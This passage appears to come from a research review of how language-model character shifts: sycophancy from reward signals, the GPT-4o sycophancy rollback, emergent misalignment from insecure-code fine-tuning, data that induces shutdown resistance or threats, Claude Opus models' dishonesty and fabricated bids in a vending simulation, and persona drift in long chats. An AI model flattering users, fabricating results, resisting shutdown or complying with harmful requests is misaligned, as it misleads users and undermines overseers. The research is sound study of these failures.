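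In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement that keeps it from increasing, with the least change to the rest of the training.

### What annotators prefer

Whether this happens in practice depends on what annotators reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of choices made by crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), users of an open website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators from five countries (Community Alignment). A judge model rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claims to explicitly validating them.

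| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, so the 55% in the invented example is realistic. But users are often right, and in those cases agreeing is the better answer. For valid factual claims, the gap between the more and less agreeable answers was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

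The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a general human preference for flattery. They also point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims might still learn to favor agreement in general, but they did not test this by training models on the datasets.

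*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also gives preference training a smaller role in sycophancy. It tests three open models through every major stage of training, using three sycophancy tests, and reports that sycophancy is typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with the formula above, which can only multiply the odds of a behaviour the model already shows. But it complicates the idea that social traits are easy to change because models learn them late. If models learn sycophancy early, then post-training adds the willingness to contradict a user, which later training might easily undo.

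According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can pass on sycophancy even when the data are neutral.

Developers can also replace annotators with a judge model that follows a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they used a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

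The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps under each rubric. Afterwards, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the rubric favoured a value, 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap between opposed rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000, and had the same sign for all 20 values. The effect was consistent but small, given that the researchers picked the values to produce it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

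### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a change of this kind to the public when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

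The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A modest change in the weight given to a reward can have this effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary reward is 0.3 higher for a correction than for agreement, and the thumbs reward is 0.5 higher for agreement. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the total is still 0.05 higher for the correction, and training at β = 10 lowers agreement from 20% to 13%. If the weight is 0.8, the total is 0.1 higher for agreement, and the same training raises agreement from 20% to 40%.

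OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem, and none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

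As in the warmth experiment, the model's manner changed and the usual tests did not detect it. The incident is weaker evidence about fragility, though, because OpenAI published no measurements of the change, did not separate the effects of the individual modifications, and called its explanation an early assessment. The tests with good results included tests of behaviour, so the failure partly reflects what OpenAI was measuring. Part of the reward also came directly from whether users liked an answer, so the training did not target character and knowledge equally.

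### Profiles of the user

OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message tries to draw the model into agreement, and labels record whether the user's claim deserves it. The researchers gave 14 models the same messages with various texts in front of them, and counted how often each model failed to challenge a claim that called for it:

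| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then 32,000 tokens of technical questions and answers | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of technical questions and answers, no profile | −1.45 |

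Personal content in a conversation increased agreement, even when it came from a different invented user. A long context or the presence of a profile alone did not. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

That range may exaggerate the difference between models. Without any added text, their rates of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.2% to 48%, and percentage points understate changes near zero. The users were synthetic and their profiles detailed, so the figures measure sensitivity to explicit information about a user, not how often deployed assistants agree when they shouldn't. The researchers did not test the models' knowledge with the same profiles in place, so it is unknown whether answers to ordinary factual questions would have shifted as much.

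## Character changes caused by unrelated training data

Ibrahim and colleagues set out to change how their models sounded, but a model's character can also change when the training data has no obvious connection with it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's group also trained the model that learned archaic bird names and then gave 38 as the number of U.S. states. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes that model as having taken on a nineteenth-century persona.

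Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on four models and trained a control copy of each on secure code. They put eight open-ended questions to every version, 30 times each. GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well they fit human values) and for coherence:

| Model | Alignment: original | Secure code | Insecure code | Coherence: original | Secure code | Insecure code |
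|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Training on secure code left the two GPT models' alignment about the same, so the flaws in the insecure code must have caused the change seen with that data. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because secure code lowered those models' alignment too, and it reduced Qwen3's coherence more than insecure code did. Some of the apparent change in the Qwen models' character is probably general damage from fine-tuning.

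Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on good behaviour in two narrow areas, harassment and illegal activity. The model then did better across a broad safety benchmark, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

Researchers have also found some of the internal features involved. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after harmful training. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and steering with it can increase or suppress the misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports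 that harmful training also weakens some features, and that strengthening some of these made misaligned models aligned again.

### An automated search for side effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these, because people had either built each one by hand or come across it by accident. Ye and colleagues automated the search, using three criteria:

1. Fine-tuning on the dataset must make a target behaviour more common than it was, by more than chance variation in the original model's rate would explain.
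2. The dataset should read like ordinary post-training data. A judge model compares datasets in pairs, and the results give each one a rating like a chess player's.
3. A reader should not expect the side effect. The researchers measure this by how often strong language models fail to predict it from the data.

Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers. One of the search methods is evolutionary. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, a program generates the data and trains a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) on it, and the search keeps the best-scoring descriptions and adds slightly edited copies of them. Other methods rewrite or filter existing data. The eight target behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, recommending drunk driving, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth century.

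A search like this can exploit weaknesses in its judges, so Ye and colleagues rescored the 9,119 candidate datasets with stronger models not used in the search. Of these, 6,575 still increased the target behaviour. One contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with a string of apologies.

The side effects often carried over to other models. When the researchers trained five more Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The share was 84% when the predicting models had guessed a dataset's effect, but 53% when none of them had. The most surprising effects therefore depend more on which model is trained.

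Ye and colleagues tested how well people could predict the effects by showing datasets to 25 machine learning researchers. They kept the answers of the 21 who passed an attention check. For each dataset, participants chose one of the eight behaviours. In 63% of cases they chose a behaviour that the dataset did induce, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets induce several behaviours.

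Neither figure is strong evidence of insight. In the test, 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the human experts. GPT-5.6 often gave it. The model still did better than the experts on the stricter measure, which was naming the behaviour that the search had aimed for. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the experts and 12.5% for guessing.

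The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. All the datasets are synthetic and far smaller than a company's post-training data. The results show that ordinary-looking text can shift a model's character, but not how often it does, because the datasets come from a search that selected for such shifts.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

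Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a similar side effect in the previous commercial version, Opus 4.7. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, meaning other AI programs that try to cheat it. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

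The difference showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a retail business. Opus 4.8 did not repeat its predecessor's misconduct, but it did worse at business because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated poorer deals. Anthropic was working on training to improve business skill without the dishonesty.

Anthropic gives no figures for the dishonesty in this account and describes no experiment that separates the effect of the business training from the other differences between the two models. The business training is also more closely related to honesty than training on bird names is. Learning to bargain with cheats may reward bluffing directly, so some of the dishonesty may have been part of the skill rather than a side effect. The case is also ambiguous as evidence on how fragile character is, because the skill and the character changed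 together.

The problem has since recurred in another form. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the later Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers in a new run of the simulation, which it finished with a record average balance of $11,182. The report does not link the fabrication to particular training data, and a task that rewards only profit may be enough to elicit it.

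### A shift of persona

According to the persona selection model, code with hidden flaws is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a competent assistant, so training a language model on it makes such characters more probable. If the simplest version of this account is right, the language model should behave badly on all sorts of subjects and describe itself as the character it has become. Different kinds of harmful data should also produce much the same change inside the network.

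The toxic persona feature fits this account, as does a result from Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026). They put narrow harmful examples in the prompt and found broad misalignment in models from four families. The weights had not changed, so the examples can only have affected which existing behaviours the models showed.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful subjects. Some of the models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. This counts against the idea that the models adopt a single coherent villain persona, but not decisively, because a villain might lie and self-descriptions are poor evidence of behaviour.

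The prediction that different training data cause a common internal change fails in some cases. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

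### A collapse of the ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training also damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters. They call this persona-model collapse. If they are right, the model should get worse at playing every role, including roles unrelated to the assistant or to villains.

They had each version of their four models play 100 characters, one of them a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In character, the model answered 30 questionnaire items about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. Their measure of consistency is

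R = 1/σ̄,

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings, averaged over all characters and items. R fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after secure code, so σ̄ grew roughly fourfold in one case and two and a half times in the other. Most of the instability therefore comes with harmless fine-tuning too. But the two kinds of instability differ. After secure code, ratings that varied usually moved by a single point, while after insecure code they more often moved by two or more.

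The models also gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente take this as a sign of cruder, all-or-nothing characters. But the characters' average ratings moved 70% further apart on the researchers' measure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of collapse, because a model that could no longer tell its characters apart should give them more similar answers.

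For a more direct test, they recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 characters, and estimated how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If characters vary equally in three directions, PR is 3; if they vary in only one, it is 1. Moving all the characters the same distance toward villainy would leave PR unchanged. In the last layer, insecure code lowered PR by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a point. This is some evidence of damage beyond a simple shift, but it is a small effect from one training run of each kind.

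Most models trained on insecure code kept high scores for caring and fairness. The original models' scores for both dropped when they played toxic characters, so most of the trained models don't resemble the characters they are supposed to have become.

### Ordinary learning from data

Li and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment needs a special explanation. They argue that it spreads like the effects of any other training, which are stronger on prompts similar to the training data. If so, misalignment should weaken as prompts become less similar to the data and grow as the model learns the data better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports the second prediction, since misalignment rose as the error on the training data fell in most of its experiments.

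To test the first, Li and colleagues collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran the original model on these prompts and on the training data, and measured how far each prompt's activation was from the training data's average (as 1 minus the cosine similarity). Then they fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure uses the best layer in each case. The researchers also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes a lot of noise, so the prediction for a single prompt would be less reliable.

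The format of the data mattered as much as its message. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code without changing the content. For example, a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became the output of a function called preferred_music_style. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, misalignment was 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format, which more closely resembles the test questions. A change of persona doesn't obviously predict this difference, because giving dangerous medical advice reflects the same character in either format.

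Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. On average, the prompted models showed almost no correlation between distance and evil, but the correlations in the four models ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the prompt therefore produced nearly the same pattern as fine-tuning (−0.65).

A fading effect doesn't rule out a change of persona either. The prompt also helps select the character, so a model might act as a reckless adviser when a question resembles its training data and as the usual assistant otherwise. Its misbehaviour would still fade as questions became less like that data. Li and colleagues have good evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but less against a switch that depends on context. The accounts can also be true at the same time, as Costa and Vicente say of a shift and a collapse.

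All three accounts rely on measurements that small details can distort. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions that Costa and Vicente also used, the average evil score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

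### A sycophantic persona that held up

If readiness to yield made a whole character easy to overwrite, a sycophantic persona should be especially vulnerable to harmful data. This was the expectation in *Context Awareness*, which fine-tuned each of 11 personas from the *Open Character Training* project on data known to cause emergent misalignment. The personas included goodness, humour, sarcasm, sycophancy and a mathematical manner. The sycophantic persona's instructions told it to praise lavishly and to adopt the user's view after even mild disagreement.

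The prediction failed on Qwen 2.5 7B. After the harmful training, all 11 personas gave fewer severely misaligned answers than the ordinary model did. The humorous persona did best, and the sycophantic one was also among the best. On Llama 3.1 8B, most personas also protected the model, but the sarcastic one made it far worse.

A model's tendency to defer to users is probably separate from how easily training data changes it. Sycophancy is also an odd starting point for harmful advice, because a flatterer wants to please. However, the experiment does not show that character training itself protects a model. It had no control with an equal amount of neutral fine-tuning, and any earlier training might make a model slower to change. The test also missed at least one harmful persona, which was designed to do covert harm but scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment before any training on the harmful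 data.

### Whether facts would be harder to move

These results do not establish that character is more fragile than knowledge. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that change behaviour and found them, but they did not search for datasets that make a model forget the boiling point of water or get long division wrong. Until someone does that with the same number of training runs, there is no comparable figure for knowledge and skills to set against the 6,575 successes in changing behaviour.

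One of their targets, a nineteenth-century persona, does involve facts. Its test includes questions such as "What year is it?", which a model in character gets wrong. Of the datasets for this persona, 85% worked on all five additional models, compared with 55% of those for recommending drunk driving. The stored facts may well be intact, but anyone who counted only the answers would conclude that this kind of data disturbs factual accuracy quite easily.

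Costa and Vicente's results are better evidence that character can change while scores on a knowledge test stay flat. None of their four models lost a detectable amount on MMLU after training on insecure code, although alignment fell by 25 to 51 points. They used 228 questions, too few to rule out a small loss, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower. Qwen3 also lost nearly half its coherence score in open conversation, so a flat MMLU score is compatible with considerable damage elsewhere, as it was for the warm models.

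Other narrow data does lower knowledge scores. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on 11 mixtures of specialised text, with about 69 million tokens from each source, to give the model different personalities. The resulting versions had distinct profiles on a questionnaire, but most MMLU scores fell, sometimes in the subject a version was named for. Health Advisor dropped from 69.8% to 62.1% on health questions, and Legal Analyst from 73.9% to 70.2% on law.

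## Drift over long conversations

A model's character can change during a conversation even though its weights stay fixed. Apart from random variation, any difference between its first answer and its fiftieth therefore comes from the text that has accumulated in the conversation. Researchers call this persona drift, and they use the term for two kinds of change. A model without special instructions may stop behaving like its default Assistant, or a model given a role in its system prompt, such as a vampire or a Socratic tutor, may stop playing it, often by returning to the default.

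Drift has two possible explanations. Each exchange may weaken the model's persona a little, whatever the subject. Or the model may work out its persona anew for each answer from the text in its context, in which case the subject matters more than the length. If length causes the drift, meaningless text of the same length should cause just as much, and the drift should grow steadily. Drift caused by content can appear immediately, and a new subject can undo it.

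### Leaving the default persona

Lu and colleagues tracked the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models through whole conversations, measuring their position on the Assistant Axis, which separates the default persona from other characters. Another language model played the user. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each of these four kinds, the researchers invented five users and had a model suggest 20 topics per user, making 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

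The models moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the Assistant's usual range, but they moved well toward the other characters in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, none of whom was attempting a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues had models play one of their 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further a model's activations were from the Assistant end during the first answer, the more often it complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as models playing a demon complied more often than those playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the Assistant. The researchers assigned these roles through prompts, so the experiment does not measure the harm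 done by gradual drift.

In one conversation, a simulated user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user mentioned worried relatives, it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, it promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. Both are clear examples of social sycophancy, the excessive validation of a user's feelings or self-image. The researchers chose these conversations to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. The study also didn't ask factual questions along the way, so we can't tell whether knowledge held up any better.

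### What the latest message explains

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then used linear regression to predict the model's position in its next answer from these embeddings. The regression accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² = 0.53–0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous answer (R² = 0.10).

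The content of a message predicted where the model ended up rather than how much it changed, which suggests that emotional messages don't each shift the character by a certain amount. Most messages in a therapy-like conversation are emotional, so once a model has moved away from the Assistant, the next message tends to keep it there.

The figure for change may still seem too low, since a model that responds to the latest message ought to move when the message changes. A simple calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. Suppose that a model's position depends only on the latest message, plus noise, and that the message accounts for 65% of the variation in position. Let ρ be the correlation between the effects of one message and the next. The latest message's effect then accounts for this share of the variation in changes:

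R² = 0.65(1 − ρ)² / (1.3(1 − ρ) + 0.7).

If neighbouring messages had nothing in common, ρ would be 0 and R² about 0.33. If ρ is 0.55, which is plausible for people who stay on one subject, R² is 0.10. A model with no memory of its earlier position could therefore produce both observed results.

Models stayed near the Assistant persona when users asked for limited tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. They moved away from it when users asked them to reflect on their own workings, describe their experiences or write in a particular author's voice, or when users disclosed emotional vulnerability. The subject of a conversation is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will drift. For example, a user might ask for a more concrete sentence or for a rougher, more ironic voice. Both are requests for help with writing, but only the second tends to move the model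 away from the persona.

Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which Qwen returned to its default persona. The user began by telling Qwen to be an information broker involved in insider trading, which put it far from the Assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it closer, and after enough of them it was back in the normal range. Qwen had complied with all the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns. Length alone can't explain the movement, because Qwen moved in both directions as the conversation got longer.

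An important weakness of the regression is that the effect it attributes to the latest message may include the effect of the earlier conversation. A user writes the tenth message after reading nine answers, and a complaint such as "You're still hedging" reflects those answers. Separating the two effects requires putting the same message after different conversation histories.

### The same question after different histories

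Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied drift in real work. They collected 57 sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Most sessions were software projects, and they ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

At a chosen point in a session, the researchers copied the model's context, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so that no question could influence a later one. They also asked each question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure as the session text. The main set of five questions asked the model about itself as a programmer, such as which language was its favourite and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the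 cautious, impersonal register of a default assistant. For example, an answer that opened by disclaiming personal preferences could score 3, while one that simply chose Python and praised it scored 0.

The drift gap is the average difference between the two conditions:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (J_filler − J_session),

where n is the number of questions and J is the average score for a question. On one long session, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real text. Its gap was 2.23 − 1.40 = 0.83, more than a quarter of the scale.

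Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organizations on that session, which ran to 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by the agent. They used 12 snapshots for every model except Kimi K2.6, which had one. In 17 of the 23 models, the gap was at least 0.30. Some examples show the range:

| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
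| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A small gap between the two conditions can have different causes. Llama 3.3 70B kept an assistant's register in both. Claude Opus 4.1 already answered personally after filler, so the other condition could shift its register only slightly.

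The score also covers only part of what "persona" suggests. A model that says it likes Python is not being sycophantic or especially agreeable, and the models' answers about what they were changed little. In six models that drifted, the gap averaged 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.63 on questions about the relationship, such as "Are we friends?". Claude wrote the answers in the long session, so other companies' models may have been partly imitating its style.

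The shift usually came early. When Ding and colleagues took more snapshots near the start of the session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step and 0.84 after 1,500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but a gap of 0.68 at step 25. In the full set of 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already present at the first snapshot and then shrank slightly. Compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a summary to save space, changed the gap by an average of only −0.03 across 169 compactions.

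Text from unrelated real sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, shifted the register about as much as the original session did. These results are better explained by the model responding to the kind of text in its context than by its character gradually eroding.

But the comparison with filler also subtracts any effect of length. In a further check, the gap was 0.20 relative to filler and 0.68 relative to an empty context. The difference of 0.48 seems to come from having any long text before the question, even nonsense, and is larger than the 0.20 added by the real work. The check does not show whether twice as much filler would have lowered the score further, as the wearing-away account predicts.

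The size of the effect is also uncertain because it varies with the judge model. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judge models, with a combined estimate of only 0.037. The evidence is firmer for models with large gaps, such as Qwen3-32B, which had an average gap of 0.469 and drifted in all 57 sessions. Newer models still differ widely, from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

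In one of two comparisons with knowledge and skill, Ding and colleagues asked 22 of the models five factual questions, such as the capital of France and the product of 7 and 8. The gap was zero in 21 models, and missing answers explain the exception. This result supports the fragility hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because the questions were so easy that only a severe loss of knowledge would have changed the score.

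To test skill, the researchers had three models continue the long session from 25 points, after either the real preceding text or equally long text from an unrelated session by a GPT model. The arguments in the models' tool calls (the instructions they send to other software) matched the original next step better after the real text, by 0.15 to 0.22. When the researchers counted missing calls as failures, the gain shrank and was statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6. In Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 when the preceding text concerned the same kind of task and 0.02 when it did not, so it probably came from useful information in the context. The text that made the register less assistant-like therefore also improved the models' skill.

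These results appear to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed near the Assistant while coding. One reason is that Lu and colleagues measured answers to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. The two studies may also measure different things. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of the axis, its activations recovered but its register did not.

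### Assigned characters that fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, Michael Scott and the vampire Lestat. The open models had 4 to 49 billion parameters. The study also tested each model without a character for comparison. The dialogues lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real ones. In half of them, the user interviewed the character, with questions such as what its favourite book was. In the other half, the user asked for help with tasks, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

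The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions at each one. As the dialogues got longer, the models showed less of their assigned character's knowledge and style and broke character more often. Their scores on a Big Five interview moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no character assigned. A program that detects distinctive word combinations found 41% fewer differences between responses with and without a character at the end than at the start.

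Models also returned to their default behavior when asked for harmful information. Those playing characters were at first more willing to answer than those without characters, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, initially answered a question about hurting someone in character, but after 102 rounds it refused. Losing the assigned character can therefore make a model safer, but it can also defeat the product's purpose, as when a Socratic tutor starts giving students the answers.

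The persona faded less in larger models, but it faded measurably even in the largest. Every dialogue fit within the model's context limit, so the character description was always available. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) discusses a possible reason the description still loses influence. To compute each new token, a model combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to 1, a process called attention. As the conversation grows, the same total is spread over more text, which can leave less for the description in the system prompt. If every token had equal weight, a 200-token description would receive 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in one of 100,000. Real models distribute attention very unevenly, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

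Most measures of the character fell faster when the user wanted tasks done than in interviews, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens. Dilution alone does not explain this difference, because it would make a character fade equally fast in any conversation of the same length. The interviews kept prompting the model to answer in character. Recipes and travel plans, however, are the kind of practical request that kept models near the Assistant in Lu and colleagues' conversations.

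Even so, the characters also weakened during interviews, and answers to questions about a character's own background got worse at about the same rate in both settings. If only content mattered, a hundred questions addressed to Lestat should have kept the model in character. This is the study's best evidence that length itself has some effect.

That effect may level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied models that had to keep to a goal, such as writing in a formal tone while a user pressed for something chattier. At each turn they measured D, the difference between the model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted the equation

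D_next − D = a + bD.

If b is negative, drift slows as it grows and levels off, on average, at D = −a/b. For example, if a were 8 and b were −0.4, drift would level off at 20, and drift that started at 10 would rise to 14, then 16.4, then 17.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the goal.

A negative b is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise also produces one. An unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one even if nothing is pulling the model back. The fact that D stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns is stronger evidence, but the conversations lasted only about ten turns and tested adherence to a goal, so they don't show whether a character stops fading after a hundred rounds.

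### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, no person is there to bring them back to the subject, and each answer becomes part of the next prompt. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with an invented background while another gave advice. Clients often began to talk like advisers, a failure known as echoing. Luo and Laban then relabelled the speakers in the transcript, without changing the weights or the personas, so that each model received its own lines labelled as its own and the other model's lines labelled as a partner's.

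Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary transcripts, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. The clients' personas also drifted modestly less, though DeepSeek-V3.2 showed no reliable change in how clients described their motivation. New labels should not restore a persona that has been lost, so much of the failure in these conversations seems to have come from confusion about who had said what.

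When two copies of the same model talk to each other, they often settle into a recognizable pattern, or attractor state. Ko and Geiping mention Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains this drift as a small bias that compounds. If each message were 5% more effusive than the last, nobody would notice in a single reply, but after 30 messages the effusiveness would grow by a factor of 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3. It accumulates only in the transcript, so a new conversation starts again from the original level.

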